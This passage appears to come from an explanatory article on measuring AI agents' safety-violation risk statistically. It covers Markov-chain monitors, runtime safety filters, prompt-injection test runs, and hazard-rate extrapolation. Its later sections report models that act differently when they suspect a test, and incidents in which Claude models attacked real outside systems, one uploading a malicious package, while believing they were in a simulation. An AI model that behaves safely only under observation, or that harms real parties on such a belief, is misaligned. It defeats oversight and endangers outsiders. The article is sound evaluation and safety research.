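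A chain also lets the evaluator reuse old measurements. If the company installs a new mail filter, only the transitions out of "holding data" should change. The evaluator can remeasure those with runs that start in that state and keep the old estimate of how often the agent opens the file, as long as the filter doesn't change what the agent does before reaching that state.

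## Unbounded histories and long horizons

A finite chain leaves out most of what an agent has read and done. The agent's full state includes its transcript, its memory and every file it can open, so there are too many full states to list, and exact model checking of the full agent is impossible. A run may also have no fixed end, and sampling does not work without one.

Dengler and colleagues note that estimating a property with a horizon, such as P=?[F≤30 leaked], by sampling requires neither a list of states nor the Markov assumption. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares sampling to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the number of people asked, not the size of the population.

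P=?[F leaked], the probability that a run ever leaks, is harder to estimate than the probability that it leaks within a fixed number of steps. If the evaluator stops a run at call 30 without a leak, we know it didn't leak within 30 calls, but it might have leaked at call 31.

### Different histories in the same state

Keeping the full state would satisfy the Markov assumption. But each call adds text to the transcript, so a run almost never returns to an earlier full state, and two runs soon have no more states in common. Nearly every transition is then observed only once, which is too little data to estimate its probability. The evaluator therefore has to merge histories, even though the merged histories can differ in their risk of reaching an unsafe state.

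Suppose the office agent opens the price file at one of two equally common moments. In "late" runs, it opens the file when it has almost finished its reply to the customer, and each later call leaks with probability 0.1 and finishes the run with probability 0.4. In "early" runs, it opens the file before starting its research, and each later call leaks with probability 0.001 and finishes the run with probability 0.049. Once the file is open, both kinds of run are in the state "holding data".

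Late runs make 2 calls from this state on average, and early runs make 20. One late run and one early run together therefore average 22 calls and 0.22 leaks, so a chain fitted to many such pairs has a leak probability of 0.01 per call. The table shows the probability of a leak within a given number of calls after the agent opens the file.

| Calls | Late runs | Early runs | True average | Fitted chain |
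|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 1.3% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| no limit | 20% | 2% | 11% | 11% |

The chain gives the correct eventual rate but underestimates the risk of the next call by a factor of five, because it spreads the leaks evenly over the many harmless calls in early runs. Sampling with a horizon of five calls would give 9.9%, apart from sampling error.

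The evaluator could fix this chain by adding the predicate "has drafted a reply". But 20 predicates allow about a million states, and most of them would not appear in any recorded run. Some dependence on history will therefore usually remain, and the error it can cause grows with the horizon. If the absolute errors in the chain's next-step probabilities sum to at most η at each step, the error over T steps is at most Tη/2.

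### What a test of Markov order can miss

A first-order chain predicts the next state from the current one alone, and a second-order chain also uses the state before it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the two with the Akaike information criterion:

ΔAIC = 2 × (extra parameters) − 2 × (gain in log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the recorded transitions, and a negative ΔAIC rejects the first-order chain. The artificial trajectories that failed this test failed by a wide margin, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310, but the dependence in those trajectories affected ordinary transitions throughout each run.

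Dependence that affects only rare violations is much harder to detect. Suppose the records contain 1,000 calls from "holding data" after each of two previous states, with 4 leaks after one and 1 after the other. Using two leak rates instead of one raises the log-likelihood by 0.966 and adds one parameter, so ΔAIC is 2 − 1.93, or +0.07. The test therefore keeps the single rate, even though one observed rate is four times the other. That is reasonable with so few leaks, but the two risks may still differ.

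Testing whether the next step depends on a longer history soon requires too much data, because each possible history has its own set of next-step probabilities. In a five-state chain where any state can follow any other, there are 25 possible sequences of two states but 3,125 of five. An evaluator who suspects that a particular early event matters can instead start many runs in the same abstract state, some with that event in their history and some without, and compare how often they break the rule.

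### SafetyDrift and the missing finish

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, fitted a chain to 357 trajectories of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. The agent worked on 40 simulated tasks, ten in each of four categories, and its runs lasted between 2 and 25 steps. At every step, 12 fixed rules assigned one of five risk levels. The rules combine the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its latest action can be undone. These are the transition probabilities estimated from 285 of the trajectories:

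| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

In this chain, a run reaches "violated" with probability 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually violate safety.

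The eventual probability is 1, whatever the other numbers are, because "violated" is the chain's only absorbing state and a run can reach it from every other level. The chain has no state for a finished task. Dhodapkar and Pishori say the result occurs because data exposure and tool use can only increase. But one-way movement alone doesn't explain it, since the office agent's chain also moves in one direction and that agent leaks in only 4% of runs.

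Removing "finished" from the office agent's chain has the same effect. If we rescale the remaining probabilities so that each row adds up to 1, an agent in "clean" opens the file with probability 2/7 at each call, and an agent in "holding data" leaks with probability 1/11. Every run now leaks eventually, after 14.5 calls on average, although we haven't changed how the agent behaves before it finishes.

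The recorded runs also contradict a literal reading of the claim:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| system administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Of the 357 runs, 186 (52%) contained a violation. The published transition probabilities imply an 85% chance of a violation within 25 steps for a run that starts at "safe". Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and they recommend using the probability within the expected length of a task. But their finite-horizon figures assume that the agent keeps working for the whole horizon. Adding a "finished" state would remove that assumption.

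An agent that never stops is certain to commit a violation eventually if its risk per step never falls below some fixed positive value, but not if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk is 10% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the probability of ever having a violation is only about 19%, even though one remains possible at each step.

Pooling the task categories into one chain obscures large differences between them. The pooled chain gives a five-step violation probability of 46.3% from "mild" but 29.5% from "critical", although "critical" is supposed to be worse. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that runs at "mild" come disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. When they fitted a separate chain for each category, the five-step probability from "mild" was 85.1% for communication. From any level, it was 56% to 67% for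 data handling and below 5% for both technical categories.

The 100% rate for communication also depends on how a violation is defined. The labels are based on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. If an agent reads a sensitive file and then emails a client, the rules can count a violation even when the email contains nothing sensitive. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that this may inflate the rate. The rules also partly ignore the order of events. Under the printed definitions, an agent commits a violation if it fetches a web page, then reads a sensitive file and then irreversibly changes a local file, even though it sent nothing after reading the sensitive file.

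A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those a model predicts, rejected the first-order chain (p < 0.001). The first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a second-order chain and 83.6% for a third-order one. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the first-order chain because it is simpler and a second-order monitor was no better at detecting violations.

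The monitor looks up the probability of reaching an unsafe state within five steps, given the agent's current level and task category, and raises an alarm if that probability is too high. On 72 test trajectories, it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. An LLM that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

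However, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, without looking at what the agent does, would probably score the same. The researchers split the trajectories so that the test set had the same mix of categories and outcomes as the whole. It should therefore contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. The rule would then catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), which exactly matches the reported rates. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that tracking the agent's risk level adds anything to knowing the task category. If it adds nothing, that would also explain why the second-order monitor did no better.

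### Estimating "eventually" without a horizon

An evaluator can sample an unbounded property directly if every run is certain to end. The office agent always stops eventually, so the evaluator can let each run finish and count the leaks. If the harness stops every run after 200 calls, "ever" means "within 200 calls", provided that the deployed agent has the same limit.

If a run is not certain to terminate, the evaluator needs other information about the system. Koushik Sen and colleagues proposed a sampling method for unbounded properties in 2005, but Daca and colleagues report that later researchers found it incorrect. Younes, Clarke and Zuliani described two alternatives in 2010. One uses a complete map of the chain's possible transitions to find the states from which no violation can follow. The evaluator can stop a run once it reaches one of these states.

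The other alternative stops each run at random, with some small probability after every step, and gives the violations it observes extra weight to compensate. If the stopping probability is 1%, only 0.66% of runs continue past 500 chances to stop, so a leak right after that point counts as about 152 leaks. The estimate is right on average, but a few late leaks can dominate it. Its reliability depends on how quickly the chance of a late violation shrinks, and working that out requires the chain's second-largest eigenvalue. Daca and colleagues point out that computing this eigenvalue is as hard as the original problem.

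Their own method requires only a finite Markov chain and a lower limit, p_min, on its nonzero transition probabilities. The evaluator watches each run for a set of states that the agent seems unable to leave. Suppose an agent keeps alternating between "checking for mail" and "waiting". Either it will do so forever, or at least one of these states has a way out with probability p_min or more. If p_min is 0.01 and the agent has visited each state 500 times without leaving the pair, the chance of having missed a way out is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The evaluator can then stop the run and record it as safe, after allowing for this error.

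This works poorly for LLM agents. If p_min were one in a million, the same reasoning would require about 4.6 million visits to each state for 99% confidence, and the true minimum for a sampled LLM may be far lower. The full state also almost never repeats, so the evaluator would have to count visits to abstract states. But an agent that has waited 500 times may behave differently the next time because its transcript is longer, and the guarantee doesn't cover that change.

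For an agent that runs indefinitely, choosing a horizon such as one day or 1,000 calls is usually more practical. The evaluator can then report the probability of a violation within that horizon and state which memory and files the agent had at the start.

### Extrapolating from short runs

Evaluators often want to know the risk over a longer horizon than they can afford to test. The simplest approach assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the probability of a violation at the next step is the same however long the run has lasted. At 0.1% per step, the probability of at least one violation is

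1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

over 1,000 steps, and 9.5% over 100.

A test of 100 steps can't show whether the rate stays constant afterwards. Suppose the office agent's instructions forbid sharing supplier prices, but after 100 calls the harness shortens the transcript and drops this instruction. If the risk then rises to 0.5% per call, the probability of a leak within 1,000 calls is 99%. If the agent instead settles into safe routine work after 100 calls, with a risk of 0.01% per call, the probability is 17%. The first 100 calls look the same whether the risk later stays constant, rises or falls.

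Most evidence about hazard rates for agents concerns failing a task rather than breaking a safety rule. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, compared agents' success on 170 tasks with the time people needed for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

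Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate explained these results well. Each agent would then have a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The model also predicts the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, as a share of the 50% horizon:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

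For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, but hadn't done a formal statistical comparison. Across METR's models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant rate predicts that it would be about three times shorter.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with the Weibull distribution, which has a second parameter for the direction of the risk:

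probability of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls with time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The values for models fit the METR result, since a ratio of four to six corresponds to κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. Ord then withdrew the earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Compared with what a constant hazard rate predicts, agents do better on long tasks and worse on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon.

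The difference is large when the required reliability is high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant rate gives 99% success on tasks of 52 seconds. With κ = 0.7, the agent reaches 99% only on tasks of 8.5 seconds. Using the constant rate to extrapolate from hour-long tasks to very short ones would greatly overestimate the agent's success rate.

But the average failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if the rate for each task stays constant. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a constant failure rate of 5% per step, and the other half 0.5%. At the first step, the average rate is 2.75%. By step 51, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the easier tasks make up most of the surviving runs and the average rate is 0.9%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

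Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has κ below 1, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Repeating each task provides more information. With a constant hazard rate, succeeding four times in a row on a task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a within-task κ of about 1.6, so the risk would rise as the agent works. The same data that suggested a falling risk can suggest a rising one if the model allows for differences between tasks.

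Even this calculation assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested that assumption with two text-only reasoning models on chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer was the starting number for the next step. Qwen3-8B did 100 problems eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a problem with 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps than when it had 48. In a follow-up experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

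Zhao also compared the two halves of the 48-step problems. If the risk stays constant during a run, the probability of getting all 48 steps right is the square of the probability of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual probability was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that square, so the risk rose sharply during these runs. The result may not apply to safety violations or to tool-using agents, which can check their work.

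A safety evaluator can apply the same design to violations by recording whether each long run is still safe at fixed steps, such as 25, 50 and 100. The evaluator can then compare these records with runs of shorter tasks that begin the same way, to see whether a short test predicts even the early part of a long run.

### Using runs that were cut off

Long tests often include runs that stop before the agent finishes or breaks a rule, perhaps because the evaluator has a limited budget. Such runs are right-censored, a term from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early. A run cut off at step 10 shows that the agent was safe for 10 steps but gives no information about step 11.

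*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these methods to the step at which an agent first makes a "claim", which ends its participation. Agents that had made no claim by step 20 count as censored. The study uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for such data:

S(t) = product over steps j ≤ t of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of runs the evaluator is still observing just before step j, and dⱼ is the number of those runs in which the event happens at that step. S(t) estimates the probability that the event has not happened by step t.

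For violations, the evaluator must distinguish runs that were cut off from runs that finished. An agent that has finished its task can't break a rule later in that run, whereas an agent that the evaluator cut off might have. Suppose 100 runs of the office agent go as follows:

| Steps | Running at the start | Leak | Finish | Cut off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 2 | 48 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0 |

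After step 10, 50 of the 100 runs are still going, and the evaluator cuts off 20 of them at random. Of the 30 that continue, 10% leak. The estimate of the violation probability within 20 steps is therefore

0.02 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 7%

Counting the 20 runs as safe would give 5%, and leaving them out would give 6.25%. Treating finished runs as censored and applying the Kaplan–Meier formula to the two blocks gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. This repeats the mistake in the SafetyDrift chain, because 11.8% is the probability of a leak if no agent ever finished. Statisticians call finishing a competing risk, and they call the calculation that gives 7% a cumulative incidence estimate.

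The method assumes that the cut-off runs would have had the same risk as those that continued. This is reasonable if the evaluator chooses them at random or stops every run at the same step. The assumption is doubtful if the harness stops runs that use too much text, because an agent that is stuck and trying unusual actions may be more likely to break a rule. The evaluator can check how much the assumption matters by calculating the same best and worst cases as for crashed runs.

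*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* also fits a model of the hazard rate h at each step t:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

The term αₜ lets the risk change from step to step, and Xβ accounts for conditions such as which model the agent uses. A safety evaluator could use the same formula to test whether the risk of a violation rises during a run, or whether a new instruction lowers it. But the evaluator can estimate αₜ from the data only for steps that some runs reached. To predict the risk at step 1,000 from runs of 100 steps, the evaluator has to assume how αₜ changes after step 100.

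Even a few long runs provide some evidence about later steps, but the uncertainty is large. If 20 runs are still going at step 500 and the evaluator follows all of them until they finish or reach step 1,000 without seeing a violation, the 95% upper limit on the risk of a violation in that stretch is still 14%.

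## Users, attackers and the difference between tests and deployment

More runs and longer runs make an estimate of the violation probability more precise, but only for the users, tasks and environment in the test. The probability depends on all of these as well as on the agent, so it can change even if the agent stays the same.

Suppose 99.9% of the office agent's runs come from ordinary users, with a leak risk of 0.01% per run, and 0.1% come from attackers, who succeed 30% of the time. The violation probability is

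0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0004

or 0.04%. Attackers make one run in a thousand but cause three quarters of the leaks. If they made five runs in a thousand, the total would rise to 0.16%, with no change in the agent or in how it treats anyone.

A test that draws 1,000 runs from this mixture would include about one attack, so it is better to test the two groups separately and combine their rates with the formula. About 200 attack runs would estimate the 30% rate to within roughly six percentage points. But the test can't measure the share of attackers, because the evaluator decides how many attacks to run. SCARCE (Wang et al.) leaves that share as an adjustable input.

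Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. As with repeated tasks, this calculation depends on independence. If the agent always gives in to three attackers in ten and never to the other seven, only 30% of attackers succeed, even if each tries ten times. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than either calculation suggests.

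### Choices without probabilities

The formula also treats attackers' behaviour as independent of what the company does. Real attackers choose their methods after seeing the defences, so an evaluator can't assign a fixed probability to each method. A Markov decision process can leave such choices open. In the earlier examples the agent made the choices, but a user can make them too.

Suppose a customer can do one of two things at each turn of a conversation with the office agent. An ordinary question never causes a leak and ends the conversation with probability 0.4. Pressing for the supplier's price causes a leak with probability 0.05 and ends the conversation with probability 0.15. Otherwise the conversation continues. Write V(k) for the largest probability of a leak within k turns, over all the ways the customer could choose:

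V(k) = max(0.6·V(k−1), 0.05 + 0.8·V(k−1)), with V(0) = 0

This gives a leak probability of 5% for one turn, 9% for two and 25% with no limit. The worst-case customer presses at every turn. A customer who presses at a random 1% of turns gets a leak in 0.13% of conversations.

The average is the right number for predicting how many leaks the company will have if the mix of customers stays the same. The maximum is suitable for deciding whether to let strangers talk to the agent, because it doesn't require guessing who they are.

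But a maximum is often too close to 1 to be useful. If the customer in the example can start new conversations without limit, the maximum is 1. We had the same problem earlier when we maximised over the agent's own choices. A careful model and a reckless one with the same tools get the same result, because the maximum depends on the tools and permissions, not the model. It becomes informative when something outside the model restricts what the model can do.

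### One bound for every model behind a filter

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter between the agent and its environment. The filter lists the types of tool call that the agent may make in each state and always permits HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person. They calculate an upper limit on the probability that any model behind the filter reaches an unsafe state within T calls.

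The states come from predicates, such as "holds write permission" or "is in a protected directory". For each state s and type of call a, the evaluator lists every state that could follow and estimates their probabilities from logs. Around each estimate, Baheri and Wei draw a confidence set, containing all the distributions whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ))

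Here n is the number of logged calls used, k is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of state-call pairs with an uncertain result. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these sets contain the true distribution.

In logs from a working agent, earlier results influence which calls the agent makes later and how often, so the number of observations of a given call depends on their results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the sample size n for each combination before looking at the data and use only the first n results. If the logs contain fewer than n, the confidence set includes every distribution over the states that could follow. For logs that someone has already examined, they recommend a confidence sequence or a separate set of data.

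The calculation then works backwards from the horizon, taking the worst case twice at each step:

V(k, s) = max over permitted calls a, and over distributions q in the confidence set, of Σ q(s′) × V(k−1, s′)

V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. Maximizing over q moves as much probability as the confidence set allows, at most β/2, from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones.

No model behind the filter can have a risk above this value, even if its choices are random and depend on the whole transcript. At each step, its risk is a weighted average of the risks of the permitted calls, which can't exceed the highest of them. The company can therefore replace the model without recalculating anything, whereas ProbGuard's chain describes one particular agent. The company can also use the same logs to design the filter, because the confidence sets don't depend on which calls the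 filter permits.

Suppose the office agent's logs contain 4,000 calls of one type made from the state "holding data", and none leaked. Each call could lead to three states, one of them "leaked". With R = 50 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.066, so the upper limit on the leak probability is 3.3% per call, or about 28% over ten calls. The 3/n rule for clean records would have given 0.075% per call. Lowering the ten-call limit to 5% would take about 166,000 logged calls. The method is therefore poor at showing that a possible leak is rare. It works better when the filter can forbid the calls that might leak and the evaluator knows that the remaining calls can't.

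### The four assumptions

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- **Markov states.** Once the predicates and the call are known, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect the probabilities of what follows.
- **Irreversible harm.** A run that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
- **A safe stop.** HALT always works and is always safe.
- **Independence from the model.** The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

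The second assumption holds by definition for a safety property. The third fails if stopping does damage, as it might when an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases. The fourth is reasonable for a file system but not for people, who may respond differently to a persuasive model than to a clumsy one.

These assumptions also determine which attackers the bound covers. It covers an attacker who talks the model into a bad decision, because it allows for any sequence of permitted calls. It does not cover an attacker who changes the environment by tampering with a tool, for example so that saving a draft also sends it. The proof requires a complete list of the call's possible results, and the evaluator's list is no longer complete after the tampering.

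The first assumption can be relaxed by adding the same error term to the bound as for a fitted chain. If the next-step probabilities for histories with the same predicates differ by at most η in total, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, that is five percentage points, which equals an entire 5% risk limit.

Baheri and Wei tested for such dependence by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one. They found no significant dependence in either of their two test environments. When they removed a predicate recording whether the agent had confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 combinations it could check, so it can expose a bad set of predicates. But it can't establish that η is small. With all the predicates in place, the largest differences observed were 0.14 in one environment and 0.08 in the other. Random variation could explain both,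 but taken at face value they would allow a penalty of more than 100 percentage points in the first environment and about 40 in the second.

### What the experiments show

The first environment was a 7 × 7 grid with a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, where the true probabilities were known. Without a filter, the worst possible controller reached the block within 16 moves with probability close to 1. Baheri and Wei built a filter from 12,000 logged runs, with a risk limit of 10%. With the filter, the certified upper bound on the risk was 7.2%, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary playing the worst permitted moves reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

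Because of this caution, the filter blocked about half of all moves, whereas it would have blocked a quarter if the method could have used every logged sample. The true risk never exceeded the certified risk when the whole procedure was repeated on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes.

The second environment was a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to production files. It could do harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then changing something, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact therefore certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call,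 and the adversary caused no harm.

They also applied this filter to language model agents without refitting it. Each of seven agents made 150 runs, 39 of which contained a prompt injection with instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could choose another, and the run ended after four blocked calls in a row. The table shows results for four of the agents.

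| Agent | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scripted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3B model tended to skip the confirmation, but it improved because it went back to get it after a refusal. The 7B model did harm only when attacked, in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. Its overall harm rate of 20.7% therefore depends mostly on how many attacks the test included. If one run in a thousand contained the same attack, the rate would be about 0.08%.

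With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. At 95% confidence, this count alone puts the average unsafe rate across the seven agents below 0.29%, and the rate for any one of them below 2%. For one agent under attack, with 39 clean runs, the limit is 7.4%. The count includes the scripted agent, which was safe even without the filter, and it covers only one kind of injection. Any limit for an eighth model has to come from the certificate instead of the count, and the certificate applies only if its assumptions hold. The runs tested those assumptions only in an environment that the researchers had built themselves.

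### Agents that suspect a test

If an agent acts differently when it suspects a test, test runs do not represent its behavior in deployment, however carefully the evaluator copies the mix of users and tasks.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, which described the findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

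Write a for the share of test runs in which suspicion affects the agent's behaviour, u for its violation rate in those runs, and v for its rate in the others. The test measures

m = a·u + (1 − a)·v

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs (a = 0.96), never reaches an unsafe state in those runs (u = 0), and reaches one in 5% of the others (v = 5%). The measured rate is then 0.2%. If the agent never suspected a test in deployment, the rate there would be 5%, or 25 times as high. For the same reason, only about 40 of 1,000 clean test runs would provide evidence about v, so the 95% upper confidence limit on v would be 7.2%, instead of the 0.3% we would get by counting all 1,000.

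This is the pessimistic reading, because a model may consider that it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same whether or not it is a test). Anthropic reported, based on the model's internal activations, that awareness shaped some substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If 43% were the right value of *a* for the 1,000 clean runs, 570 would remain and the limit would be about 0.5%.

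*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models worked in a programming environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also covers only cheating in a single environment, not safety violations in general. Still, one sentence changed Fable 5.2's rate about fivefold, and a change that large could reverse a comparison between two agents.

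### Simulations that were real

Suspicion can raise a violation rate as well as lower it. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models wrongly reached this conclusion or a similar one. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and in seven runs the models broke into real outside systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

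Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. AISI had a similar incident that month while testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Both organisations later built simulations to find out how often models act this way.

| Runs | Event counted | Rate |
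|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, several models, first search | broke into a real outside system | 6 of about 141,000 (0.004%) |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 with open internet | unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 | tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 | any severely harmful action | 82% of 150 |

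The nine runs in 43 come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exact interval for that rate is roughly 10% to 36%. The AISI simulation comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), which used 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

These rates differ by a factor of about 20,000, but none of them is wrong, because they count different events in different situations. The first also covers several models. Anthropic's simulation gave the model a task with no permitted solution, and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions occur in deployment. If, for example, they occurred in one task in 10,000,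 and the 82% rate measured in the test still held, the overall rate would be about 0.008%.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the two kinds of suspicion bias a test in opposite directions. A model that recognises a simulation may do harm that it would avoid in the real world, so the test overestimates the risk, while a model that recognises a test of its alignment may hold back, so the test underestimates it. The same test can have both biases. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

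Newer Claude models did much better in AISI's simulation, where the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. Still, for suspicion alone to explain Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate, the model would have to suspect a test and hold back in 99.5% of runs, assuming it was as dangerous as Mythos 5 in the rest. In Anthropic's simulation, however, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

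Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Simulated attacks hurt nobody, but the real incidents are a strong reason to follow this advice, because Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation when it was attacking real systems. Stronger evidence that the systems were real changed its behaviour very little. In AISI's experiments, researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of such evidence. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When researchers added a section headed "do not attack", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

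Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, questioning it cannot replace running the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about what it would do predict an agent's behaviour only if, first, the answers carry over to the same model working with tools and, second, the behaviour carries over from the tested situations to real ones. Six of the seven models in AISI's experiments often failed the first condition by continuing to attack when they had said that an attack would do real harm.

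### Better tests and records from deployment

More realistic environments can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but the evaluator can't easily tell by how much, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. An automated auditor also has to invent every email and web page, and Anthropic notes that messages from supposed humans can read as though an LLM wrote them. Using real services solves that problem but creates the danger that AISI and Anthropic encountered.

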